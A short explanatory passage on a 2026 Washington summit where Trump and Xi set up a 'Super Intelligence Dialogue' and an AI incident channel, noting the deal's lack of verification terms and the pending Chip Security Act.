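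At a summit in Washington that September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled the next exchange for November at the latest, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side must disclose.

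The announced terms don't require either country to declare its chips, admit inspectors or limit training. The closest either has come to a binding check is the Chip Security Act, an American export rule that had not yet received a final vote in early December.
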